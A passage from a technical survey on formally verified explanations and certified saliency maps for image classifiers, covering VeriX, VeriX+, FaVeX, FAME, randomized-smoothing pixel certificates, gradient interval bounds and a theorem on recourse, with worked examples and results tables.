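| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | proof | none |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | counterexample | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | counterexample | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | proof | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | proof | 4, 5 |
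| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | counterexample | 4, 5, 8 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | proof | 4, 5, 8 |

One pass over the features is enough because the counterexample for feature 4 changes only features 1 to 4. Features 1 to 3 are still free at the end, so releasing feature 4 later would allow the same counterexample. Each feature in the explanation therefore comes with a counterfactual, a nearby input that gets a different label.

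All these counterfactuals lie within ε of the original image, so if a minimal explanation contains even one pixel, the image is not locally robust at ε. An image certified at ε therefore has an empty minimal explanation at that radius.

This holds only if the verifier is complete. When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain unnecessary pixels, and it may be non-empty even for a robust image.

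### Explanations and label-changing sets

A label-changing set is a set of features that can change the label when they alone vary by up to ε. Take an input with three features, all 0, and the margin

m = 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃

At ε = 1, the three features can lower the margin by up to 2, 1 and 1. No single feature can bring it below zero, nor can features 2 and 3 together, but feature 1 can with either of the others. The minimal label-changing sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The minimal explanations are {1}, which leaves only 2 and 3 free, and {2, 3}, which leaves only 1 free. *FAME* uses a three-feature example with the same two explanations.

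Each minimal explanation in this example is a hitting set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every label-changing set. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) that the minimal explanations at any radius are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal label-changing sets, and vice versa. If the fixed features include none from some label-changing set, all of that set's features are free and can change the label. If they include at least one from every label-changing set, no such set is completely free, so the label cannot change.

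According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Ignatiev and colleagues proved the version without a distance limit in 2020, and the idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already linked explanations to counterexamples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this earlier duality concerns explanations that are not tied to one particular input.

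Both kinds of set depend on the radius. For the margin above, they are as follows.

| ε | Minimal label-changing sets | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.625 | none | the empty set |
| 0.625 to 0.833 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.833 to 1.25 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| above 2.5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of explanations never falls as the radius grows, but here it falls from three to two and then to one.

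The order in which VeriX tests features determines which minimal explanation it finds. At ε = 1, the order 1, 2, 3 gives {2, 3}, while the order 2, 3, 1 gives the smaller {1}. Testing the least influential features first tends to give smaller explanations but does not guarantee the smallest.

With a fixed order, a feature can also leave the explanation as ε grows. The order 1, 2, 3 gives the explanation {2, 3} at ε = 1 but {1, 3} at ε = 1.5. Wu and colleagues colour the pixels of a handwritten 0 by the radius at which each one becomes free. Such a map is valid only if no pixel leaves the explanation as ε grows.

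Features outside one explanation can still matter. If VeriX returns {1}, feature 2 is free, but it belongs to another minimal explanation, {2, 3}. A feature is irrelevant at a given radius only if it belongs to no minimal explanation or, equivalently by the duality, to no minimal label-changing set.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the size of the smallest label-changing set is also the minimum number of features an attacker has to change. At ε = 1 that number is two, so no attack on a single feature can change the label.

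The duality leads to a different algorithm, which finds a smallest explanation. It collects label-changing sets from counterexamples, computes a smallest set of features that hits them all, and runs the verifier with those features fixed. In the example, a first counterexample might change features 1 and 2, and the algorithm might then fix feature 2. The verifier finds a new counterexample that changes features 1 and 3. Only feature 1 is in both sets, so the algorithm fixes it next, and the verifier proves that this is enough.

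La Malfa and colleagues speed up this process by searching for attacks that change few features, because smaller sets narrow down the choice faster. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often do it in practice. Wu and colleagues consider the approach too slow for images and large networks, so VeriX computes a minimal explanation rather than a smallest one.

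### Digits, traffic signs and taxiing aircraft

VeriX tests the least sensitive pixels first. It measures a pixel's sensitivity by how much the network's confidence changes when it replaces only that pixel. It sets the pixel to 0 for traffic signs but inverts it for digits, because most of a digit image's background is already 0.

The table shows average results for handwritten digits of 784 pixels at ε = 5% of the brightness range, and for traffic signs of 1,024 pixels at ε = 0.5%.

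| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: time | Signs: pixels | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity order | 180.6 | 175 s | 357.0 | 854 s |
| Random order | 294.2 | 157 s | 383.5 | 814 s |
| Sensitivity order, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 s | 385.2 | 858 s |

The incomplete verifier nearly doubled the size of the explanations for digits but made little difference for traffic signs, where the smaller radius makes simple bounds accurate enough for most pixels.

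Explanations for signs mostly lay within the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right". Explanations for digits also included scattered background pixels. The digit network had only 20 ReLUs and 92.26% accuracy, but Wu and colleagues saw the same scatter in several more complicated networks.

The researchers compared VeriX with Anchors, which selects whole segments of an image and tests by sampling whether they are enough for the label. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and selected 495 pixels on average. When the researchers replaced the remaining pixels with parts of 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs kept their label under every replacement. VeriX's explanations are guaranteed to hold, but only for much smaller changes of up to 5% or 0.5%, so the comparison does not show how they would do on the same test.

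The third application was a network that helps an aircraft stay on the taxiway. It estimates the distance to the centre line from a camera picture of 27 by 54 pixels. Since the output is a number, the explanation guarantees that the estimate changes by no more than a chosen amount. At ε = 5%, the explanations mainly followed the centre line and a more distant line. Some also covered an empty area at the bottom of the picture, and the network apparently uses that area to detect whether the line is present.

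Wu and colleagues suggest that moderate changes, such as different brightness in different weather, would therefore not endanger taxiing. But a change in brightness also alters the pixels in the explanation, which the guarantee assumes stay fixed.

Running times rose steeply with the size of the network. The table gives the average time per explanation at ε = 3%.

| Images | Network with 20 ReLUs | Network with 60 ReLUs | Convolutional network |
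|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 161 s | 616 s | 4,957 s |
| Taxiway pictures | 115 s | 387 s | 8,815 s |
| Traffic signs | 675 s | 1,830 s | 12,935 s |

A call to the verifier took less than three seconds on average, but VeriX makes at least one call for every pixel. With an incomplete verifier, VeriX could handle a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image, though the explanations were larger than necessary.

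### VeriX+ and the choice of order

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improved both the order in which VeriX tests pixels and the search. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a lower bound on the winning class's score when only that pixel varies, by up to ε. It tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, because they are the least likely to matter. VeriX's sensitivity test does not use ε, because it sets or inverts a pixel completely.

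VeriX+ also tries to free many pixels in one call. It tests half of them together and frees them all if the verifier returns a proof. Otherwise, it keeps splitting that half into smaller groups and testing those. For a given order, this binary search finds the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one. VeriX+ also saves computation by checking the most likely rival class first, because a single counterexample ends the test.

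The table compares the two programs at ε = 5% for digits and 1% for the other images.

| Images and network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92 s | 179.5 | 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439 s | 100.8 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 615 s | 333.6 | 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,898 s | 355.8 | 251 s |
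| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438 s | 465.8 | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617 s | 553.5 | 371 s |

The better order shrank the explanations for traffic signs by more than a third, so many of the pixels in VeriX's explanations were included only because of the order VeriX used. Even the improved explanations cover about a third of a traffic sign and half of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

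In a test on digits at ε = 5%, adversarial training raised the share of correctly classified images that were robust, and so had empty explanations, from 4% to 52.3%. For the remaining images, the average explanation shrank from 177 to 128 pixels. The two averages cover different images because they exclude the robust ones, but both results suggest that adversarial training lets more pixels vary without changing the label, as would happen if the network reacted less to each pixel.

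Explanations were also larger when the network was wrong, averaging 399 pixels for misclassified digits in the ordinarily trained network. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence recognised wrong predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Smaller networks first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up each verifier call by abstraction, merging units that behave alike. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If fixing a set of pixels keeps the winning class's range above all the others, that set is therefore also a verified explanation for the original network.

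They give a simplified example with three inputs, in which the network predicts class 2. These are the ranges of the two scores in the merged networks.

| Network | Inputs held fixed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Label proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden units merged into one | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| Three hidden units merged into one | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| Only two hidden units merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

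Verifying the smallest network is enough to show that input 1 can vary, but the network's ranges overlap when input 2 varies as well. Bassan and colleagues check whether a counterexample from the merged network also changes the label in the original. If it does, the input belongs in the explanation; otherwise, they undo some of the merging and try again. Here, verifying the slightly larger network proves that input 3 alone is enough.

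Given enough time, the method finds the same explanation as the standard method, which tests every pixel on the original network. It took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on traffic signs, where the average time fell from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. Most of the extra pixels were ones the standard method had not yet tested when time ran out.

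### Pixels the verifier cannot settle

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, a program that can analyse convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. On networks of that size, a branch-and-bound verifier often runs out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. When this happens while testing a pixel, the standard method keeps that pixel fixed, which leaves fewer pixels free in later tests and makes counterexamples harder to find.

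FaVeX sorts pixels into three classes: those it has proved can vary, those with a counterexample, and unknown ones. It lets the unknown pixels vary in all later tests. In one example with nine inputs, the verifier proved that inputs 1 to 5 can vary, found a counterexample for 6 and ran out of time on 7. The results for inputs 8 and 9 depend on whether the method lets input 7 vary.

| Input | Standard method (7 fixed) | FaVeX (7 free to vary) |
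|---|---|---|
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | unknown | unknown |
| 8 | proof | counterexample |
| 9 | unknown | counterexample |

Inputs 6 to 9 together form a verified explanation. Fixing only the inputs with counterexamples does not guarantee the label, because the verifier could not determine whether input 7 matters.

The drawback is that the explanation may contain inputs that could be allowed to vary. The standard run proved that input 8 can vary along with inputs 1 to 5 if 7 stays fixed, yet FaVeX keeps 8 in the explanation. FaVeX's formal definition requires that no such proof exist for any input it keeps, so the explanation in this example does not satisfy the definition. More generally, once one pixel is unknown, any later proof has to cover that pixel too, which makes proofs rare.

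In practice, the explanations were less than 3% larger than standard ones. The table gives averages for the largest networks, with 60 seconds allowed per call.

| Images and method | Pixels in explanation | With counterexample | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.25, standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 s |
| Digits, ε = 0.25, three classes | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 s |
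| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255, standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255, three classes | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 s |

The standard method found no counterexample in up to seven hours per image, so it could not show that any pixel in its explanations was needed. The experiment covered only three images per dataset. The networks had undergone certified training for radii of 0.2 and 2/255, which are smaller than the radii in the experiment, and at which many images would have had an empty explanation.

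FaVeX is faster partly because it reuses work. It can start each branch-and-bound search from the cases left by the previous one, and it looks for a new counterexample near the point where the last search ended, changing only the newly added pixels. On small networks, it was up to 16 times as fast as VeriX+'s binary search on the same verifier, mostly because it searched for counterexamples faster. On the large convolutional networks, binary search was usually slower than testing pixels one by one, because the explanations were so large that few groups of pixels could be freed together.

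### Freeing pixels in batches

A verifier cannot test all the pixels separately and then free every one that passes. In the three-feature example at ε = 1, each feature can vary alone without changing the label, but features 1 and 2 can change it together. FAME, from Airbus, IRT Saint-Exupéry and Guy Katz's group, avoids this by adding up the pixels' effects.

FAME computes a linear lower bound on the margin over each rival class. For each pixel, it calculates the maximum reduction, which is the most that varying the pixel within ε can lower the bound. Any set of pixels can be freed together if, for every rival class, their maximum reductions add up to no more than the bound's value at the original image. In the three-feature example, that value is 2.5 and the maximum reductions are 2, 1 and 1. FAME first frees the features with the smallest reductions, which are 2 and 3, and this leaves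 the smallest explanation, {1}.

With several rivals, choosing the largest set of pixels to free is NP-hard, so FAME repeatedly frees the pixel whose largest share of any one budget is smallest. Suppose the budgets against two rivals are 10 and 20, and three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third pixel and then the first. Freeing the second as well would use 12 of the first budget, which is only 10, so that pixel stays fixed. Compared with an exact optimiser, this rule left at most about nine more pixels in the explanation on average and was 9 to 12 times as fast.

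Linear bounds over the whole perturbation ball are often too loose to free many pixels. FAME therefore computes the bounds for images in which only a limited number of pixels change, frees at most that many, and recomputes the bounds with those pixels free. When it cannot free another batch, it tests the remaining pixels individually.

The table shows average explanation sizes and times at ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. In the last column, VeriX+ searches FAME's explanation for more pixels to free.

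| Images and network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2, 14 s | 225.1, 9 s | 224.4, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8, 57 s | 122.1, 6 s | 113.5, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4, 56 s | 332.7, 5 s | 332.7, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3, 185 s | 322.4, 7 s | 322.4, 138 s |

FAME alone was always faster, but its explanations were not always smaller. The two results on digits also depend on which VeriX+ figures are used for comparison. Wu and colleagues' own paper reports averages of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels for VeriX+ at the same radius, both smaller than FAME's. The FAME team took its networks from that paper, so a different choice of images or settings may explain why the VeriX+ figures differ.

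FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, on which VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory. One round freed an average of 5.5 of 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes. The full procedure's reported average is lower, at 241, even though its extra step can only free more pixels, possibly because the two averages cover different sets of images.

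### What happens when the image changes

A verified explanation stays valid if the image changes only outside it, but the radius shrinks. Suppose A is an explanation of x at radius ε, and x′ differs from x by at most η, only in pixels outside A. Then A is also an explanation of x′ at radius ε − η:

1. Take any image x″ that equals x′ on A and lies within ε − η of x′.
2. It also equals x on A, because x′ and x are the same there.
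3. By the triangle inequality, its distance from x is at most (ε − η) + η = ε.
4. The guarantee for x therefore covers x″, which has the same label as x and x′.

In the three-feature example, {1} is an explanation at ε = 1. Raising x₂ and x₃ to 0.4 lowers the margin to 1.7. If both then vary by up to 0.6, the margin stays at or above 0.5, so {1} is still an explanation at that radius. If they vary by up to 1, the margin can fall to −0.3, so {1} is no longer an explanation at ε = 1.

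The set may also stop being minimal. If x₂ and x₃ rise to 0.8, the margin is 0.9 and the remaining radius is 0.2. All three features together can lower the margin by only 0.8, so the empty set is enough. For an image with a certificate, the explanation is empty and every pixel lies outside it, so the argument gives the familiar result that a neighbour at distance η has a certificate at radius ε − η.

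This guarantee does not cover changes to the explanation's own pixels. For example, with the margin 1 − 100x₁ − 0.5x₂ and ε = 1, the set {1} is a minimal explanation at the origin because changing x₂ alone can lower the margin only to 0.5. But raising x₁ by 0.02 changes the label.

A bound on the network's slopes can partly fill this gap. Suppose the verifier has proved that the margin is at least v while A is fixed, and that changing the pixels in A by up to η changes the margin by at most K·η. Then A remains an explanation at radius ε − η as long as K·η is less than v. In the last example, v = 0.5 and K = 100, so x₁ may change by less than 0.005. VeriX records only whether a proof exists, but verifiers based on bounds compute v anyway.

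Even when the old set remains valid, the program may return a different one. For the margin 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ at ε = 1, either feature alone is a minimal explanation, and VeriX keeps whichever it tests last. In a nonlinear network where two pixels have nearly equal sensitivity, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order. The explanation can then change from {1} to {2}, even though both sets have a full guarantee. VeriX+ and FaVeX also compute their order from the image. FAME's batches do not need an order, but its costs change with the image, and it tests the last pixels one at a time.

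Programs could avoid such jumps by first testing whether the previous image's explanation still works, which takes one call to the verifier. The published experiments on these programs focus on size, time and whether the guarantee holds, so they do not show how often explanations of neighbouring images differ.

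## Certificates for saliency maps, and whether a map should be stable

A saliency map can have a certificate separate from the label's. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel of a map individually. Their method adds noise to the image and counts votes, as randomized smoothing does for labels, so it works with any network and any kind of map.

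### A vote on every pixel

Votes need a fixed list of answers, but saliency scores can take any value. Anani and colleagues therefore rank the pixels and mark the top K% with 1 ("important") and the rest with 0. They then follow these steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute the map of each copy and mark its top K%.
3. Count how often each pixel gets a 1 and how often a 0.
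4. Certify the more common answer if its true share exceeds τ = 0.75 with 99.9% confidence. Otherwise, abstain on that pixel.

With K = 50, the program certifies a pixel as important if it is in the top half of 97 maps, and as unimportant if it is in the top half of only 3. It abstains if the count is 60. A count of 76 is also too low, because it could be due to chance. Certifying a single pixel as important requires a count of about 89, or higher if the confidence level has to cover all the pixels at once.

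Every certified pixel has the same ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee when they say that a certified mark cannot change within this radius. A pixel with a true share of 76% could have a share of only 51% at the edge of the ball. The majority answer there would be the same, but a new run would probably abstain.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the radius is only large enough for an attacker to change 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each. More noise gives a larger radius but fewer certified pixels. A stricter threshold also enlarges the radius, but at τ = 0.95 the program certified nothing, because even a unanimous vote of 100 copies proves only that the share is above 93%.

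The certificate covers only the map that results from the vote, not the label or the ordinary map of the original image.

### Results by kind of map

Anani and colleagues tested 12 kinds of saliency map on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. They also combined photographs of different classes into 2 by 2 grids and measured what fraction of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's photograph, where a quarter would lie by chance.

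The table summarises the results for ResNet-18. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network to the pixels. Some maps describe the last convolutional layer and are then enlarged to the size of the image.

| Map | Pixels certified | Important pixels in the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | the most at this layer | nearly all at K = 10 |
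| LRP, input | second most | nearly all at K = 10 |
| Gradient and integrated gradients, input | almost none | a high share of the few certified |
| CAM and Grad-CAM, last layer | many | nearly all at K = 10 |
| Gradient, last layer | among the most at this layer | about a quarter |

The gradient map of the last layer is stable because it is an almost constant grid pattern, which contains little information about the photograph. When Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important at the input layer, the network's confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE, so those maps were both informative and stable.

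RISE draws its random masks on a 6 by 6 grid, and this coarseness probably helps its maps withstand noise. RISE also takes a lot of computation, since one certified map with 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 runs of the network.

The share of certified pixels depends heavily on K. If a method ranked the pixels at random, each pixel would be in the top group in about half the maps at K = 50, and the program would certify almost no pixels. At K = 5, each pixel would be outside the top group in 95% of the maps, so the program would certify most pixels as unimportant. A high share of certified pixels at a small K is therefore weak evidence that a map is stable.

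### Guarantees on the top pixels as a group

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) had already used noise to certify saliency maps, but its guarantee is a single number for the whole map, a lower bound on how many of the top k pixels stay in the top k under any change to the image of ℓ2 length up to ε.

One method averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image, with every pixel's score between 0 and 1. For an averaged score s, Φ⁻¹(s) changes by at most ε/σ within the ball, the same bound that holds for vote shares in randomized smoothing. If Φ⁻¹(s) for one pixel is at least 2ε/σ higher than for another, the second pixel's score cannot exceed the first's anywhere in the ball.

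If k = 10 and the 8th pixel is at least this far ahead of the 12th, could fewer than eight of the top ten pixels stay in the top ten?

1. At least one of the top eight would have to drop out.
2. At least three pixels from below rank 10 would have to enter, so one of them would come from rank 13 or lower.
3. That pixel would have overtaken one of the top eight, which the gap rules out.

So at least eight pixels remain. In general, at least i of the top k pixels remain if the gap between ranks i and 2k − i is large enough.

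The average also contains sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, a common choice for SmoothGrad, the error on an ImageNet photograph can be as large as 0.395, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 to be told apart reliably. With 8,192 copies, the error is at most 0.031. Even then, SmoothGrad's guarantees were useless, probably because a few very large slopes set the scale and most pixels score close to 0.

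Levine and colleagues therefore set the top pixels in each noisy map to one and the rest to zero before averaging the maps. A pixel's score is then the share of noisy copies in which it is among the top pixels, the same quantity that Anani and colleagues later compared with a threshold. This method gave useful guarantees on ImageNet at ε = 0.03.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) derives a considerably tighter bound on the same overlap. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) applies the top-k measure to class activation maps, and *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) gives an upper bound on how much an attacker can change the whole map. Anani and colleagues object that such guarantees don't identify which pixels are reliable, and that a few unstable pixels can spoil the result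 for the whole image.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training for labels makes saliency maps more stable. On MNIST it barely helped. Under attack, 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels stayed in that group, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues found a much larger gain on the same dataset. Levine and colleagues used a large attack, with an ℓ2 length of 10, but a network trained specifically for stable maps still kept more than 80% of the top pixels in that group. How much adversarial training helps seems to depend on the network and the attack.

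### Interval bounds on the gradient

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) certifies the network's own gradient map, without noise or voting. The method computes an interval for every unit, as in interval bound propagation, and then uses intervals in the backward pass that computes the gradient. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the gradient at every pixel, valid for all inputs in the ball, and takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

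The two-input network from earlier sections has the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its gradient is (−s₁ − s₂, −s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Each slope is 1 if its ReLU is active, 0 if inactive, and between 0 and 1 if unstable.

| Centre and radius | s₁ | s₂ | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.2), ε = 0.16 | 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 |
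| (0, 0), ε = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 |

The intervals prove that x₁ never matters less than x₂ in the ball around (0.5, 0.2), even though the gradient changes there. For the ball around the origin, they include the gradient (−2, 1), which no input has, because each entry is bounded separately although both depend on the same two ReLUs. The method is therefore sound but not complete.

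An attacker may want the map to match a chosen target. Wicker and colleagues move each entry of the target to the nearest value in its interval, which gives the allowed map closest to the target. If that map is still too different from the target, no image in the ball can produce a map close enough to match it.

The intervals for ordinary networks are too wide to prove anything, so Wicker and colleagues add the intervals' total width to the training loss. If the width is zero, the gradient is constant and the network is linear throughout the ball. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the strongest penalty produced a straight decision boundary.

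On MNIST, each increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. For a fully connected network, Wicker and colleagues proved that no image, whether or not it resembles a digit, could produce any of 20 target maps concentrated in a corner. That certificate is unusually broad, but a nearly linear network would easily satisfy it.

On small medical images, the penalty lowered accuracy by 5 points for skin photographs and 3 for chest X-rays. An ordinary network for the X-rays also resisted attacks on its maps well, but the intervals could not certify it. Adversarially trained networks have the same problem with label certificates.

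The penalty also made more labels certifiable. This may be because steadier slopes make the labels more robust, but training on intervals also tightens the intervals used to certify labels, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### When the label must survive extra pixels

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in a different sense. They divide a photograph into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest scores and blank out the rest. The explanation is stable if restoring some of the blank patches doesn't change the network's label. In one example, the network gave the label "loggerhead sea turtle" when shown only the patches that LIME selected, but restoring three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

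An explanation has hard stability at radius r if restoring any r or fewer blank patches leaves the label unchanged. Checking every combination becomes impractical as r grows. There are about 530,000 ways to restore up to three of the 147 blank patches, and about 10¹⁵ ways to restore up to ten.

An earlier method, MuS, certifies hard stability by averaging the network's output over copies of the input in which each patch is kept with probability λ. Restoring a patch affects only the copies that keep it, so it changes an average score between 0 and 1 by at most λ. Restoring r patches can therefore lower the winning class's score and raise another class's score by up to rλ each. The winning class leads by at most 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). For λ = 0.25, the limit is two patches, and averaging this heavily also lowers accuracy.

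Soft stability is the share of ways to restore up to r patches that leave the label unchanged. Jin and colleagues estimate it from random samples, without altering the network. To get within 0.05 of the true share with 95% confidence, they need 738 samples (ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), rounded up), regardless of the number of patches or the radius r.

They also give a sampling test for hard stability. If 59 random samples all keep the label, with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possibilities change it. This guarantee is much weaker than hard stability, which allows no exceptions. If exactly one of the 530,000 possibilities changed the label, 59 samples would miss it 99.99% of the time. Soft stability also depends mostly on the largest additions, since 98% of the ways to restore up to three patches restore exactly three.

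On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had higher soft stability than integrated gradients and another gradient-based method. All four did better than random patches. LIME's result here is compatible with its poor result in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiment, because LIME hides patches in much the same way as Jin and colleagues' test but may still select different patches when the photograph changes slightly.

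Mild averaging, with λ of at least 0.5, usually improved soft stability and cost little accuracy, especially for transformers.

### A steady map of an unsteady network

Methods for certifying saliency maps are based on the assumption that stability is desirable. But if a network's gradient changes from one image to the next, a gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge this about their own attacks, in which the gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at both the original and the altered image.

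They still consider fragile maps a problem, because users often take a map to show what caused a prediction, rather than how infinitesimal changes to pixel values would affect it.

Agarwal and colleagues want explanations to follow the network's internal computations. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found neighbouring points with the same label but very different hidden-layer values. They therefore divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the hidden layer or in the output scores, instead of only by the change in the input. On three datasets of financial and legal records, SmoothGrad was the most stable method by these measures.

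Dividing by the change in the output does not fully answer the objection. Take the rippled margin from an earlier section:

m = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x₁) + 0.5x₂

Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.00157 changes the gradient from (10, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and the margin by only 0.01. The relative change in the map is 1, so the ratio is 100, which counts as very unstable even though the map gives the correct slope at both points.

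A better reply is that a correct slope may be useless for the changes a user cares about. Raising x₁ by 0.1 from the origin lowers the margin by 0.005, whereas extrapolating from the slope of 10 there predicts a rise of 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives the map (0, 0.5), which is wrong for changes of 0.001 but much better for changes of 0.1. Whether a steady map is faithful therefore depends on the size of the change it is meant to describe.

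Whether a steady map is accurate also depends on which network the user runs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives exactly the gradient of the averaged score. If the user makes predictions with that averaged score, SmoothGrad's map is steady and correct for them, apart from sampling error. Wicker and colleagues' training also changes the network, so the network's gradient map becomes steadier without becoming less accurate.

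### Advice cannot always change smoothly

Some people want an explanation to provide recourse, which means telling them how to get a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both always provide recourse and vary continuously with the input.

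They define recourse for a person who can move their input x by at most a fixed distance. If an acceptable input y lies within that distance, the attribution must point from x towards such a y, but its length does not matter. Otherwise, the attribution can be anything.

A one-dimensional example is enough for a proof. Suppose a program accepts x if |x| ≥ 1, and a person can change x by at most 1.

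1. At x = −0.5, the person can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution must point left and be negative.
2. At x = 0.5, the person can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive.
3. A continuous function that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 equals zero at some point c between them.
4. At c, the nearer of −1 and 1 is at most 1 away, so recourse is possible and the attribution must not be zero.

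Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no continuous attribution provides recourse everywhere. Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to images by placing a one-dimensional example of this kind along a line through the input space.

The attribution φ(x) = x points the right way for every rejected person except one exactly at 0. This one failure still matters because software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Dividing x by its absolute value gives −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so two nearly identical people on opposite sides of 0 get opposite advice.

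Fokkema and colleagues describe a program that scores a portrait by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts it if the difference is large enough. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero for every pixel, although darkening the background would get the portrait accepted. On a rejected portrait, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave flat maps. Following a flat map means changing every pixel by the same amount, which does not affect the contrast, so none of these maps shows how to get the portrait accepted.

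Explanations can escape the theorem in several ways:

- **The accepted inputs form a convex set.** Every rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves continuously with it. If the program accepts only x ≥ 1, the advice "move right by 1 − x" never jumps. Few image classifiers are likely to have such simple regions.
- **The explanation lists several options.** In the example above, it could give both changes that lead to acceptance, −1 − x and 1 − x. Both vary continuously, and the person can see which is within reach. If the list leaves out changes that are too large, however, options can still appear and disappear suddenly.
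- **The explanation uses a more abstract feature.** "Increase the contrast" is the same advice for every rejected portrait. Someone whose portrait has no contrast still has to choose whether to darken or lighten the background.
- **The advice may jump at some inputs.** Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse more important than continuity. A method that points to the nearest accepted input jumps only where two or more are equally near. Such inputs are rare in a mathematical sense, but many people may be close to one.

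The theorem also doesn't apply to explanations that aren't meant to provide recourse. For example, the gradient of the score x² is 2x, which is continuous and correctly gives a slope of zero at x = 0. Neither Anani and colleagues' certified pixels nor the pixel sets that a verifier finds indicate in which direction to change the image, so the theorem doesn't rule out certifying them.
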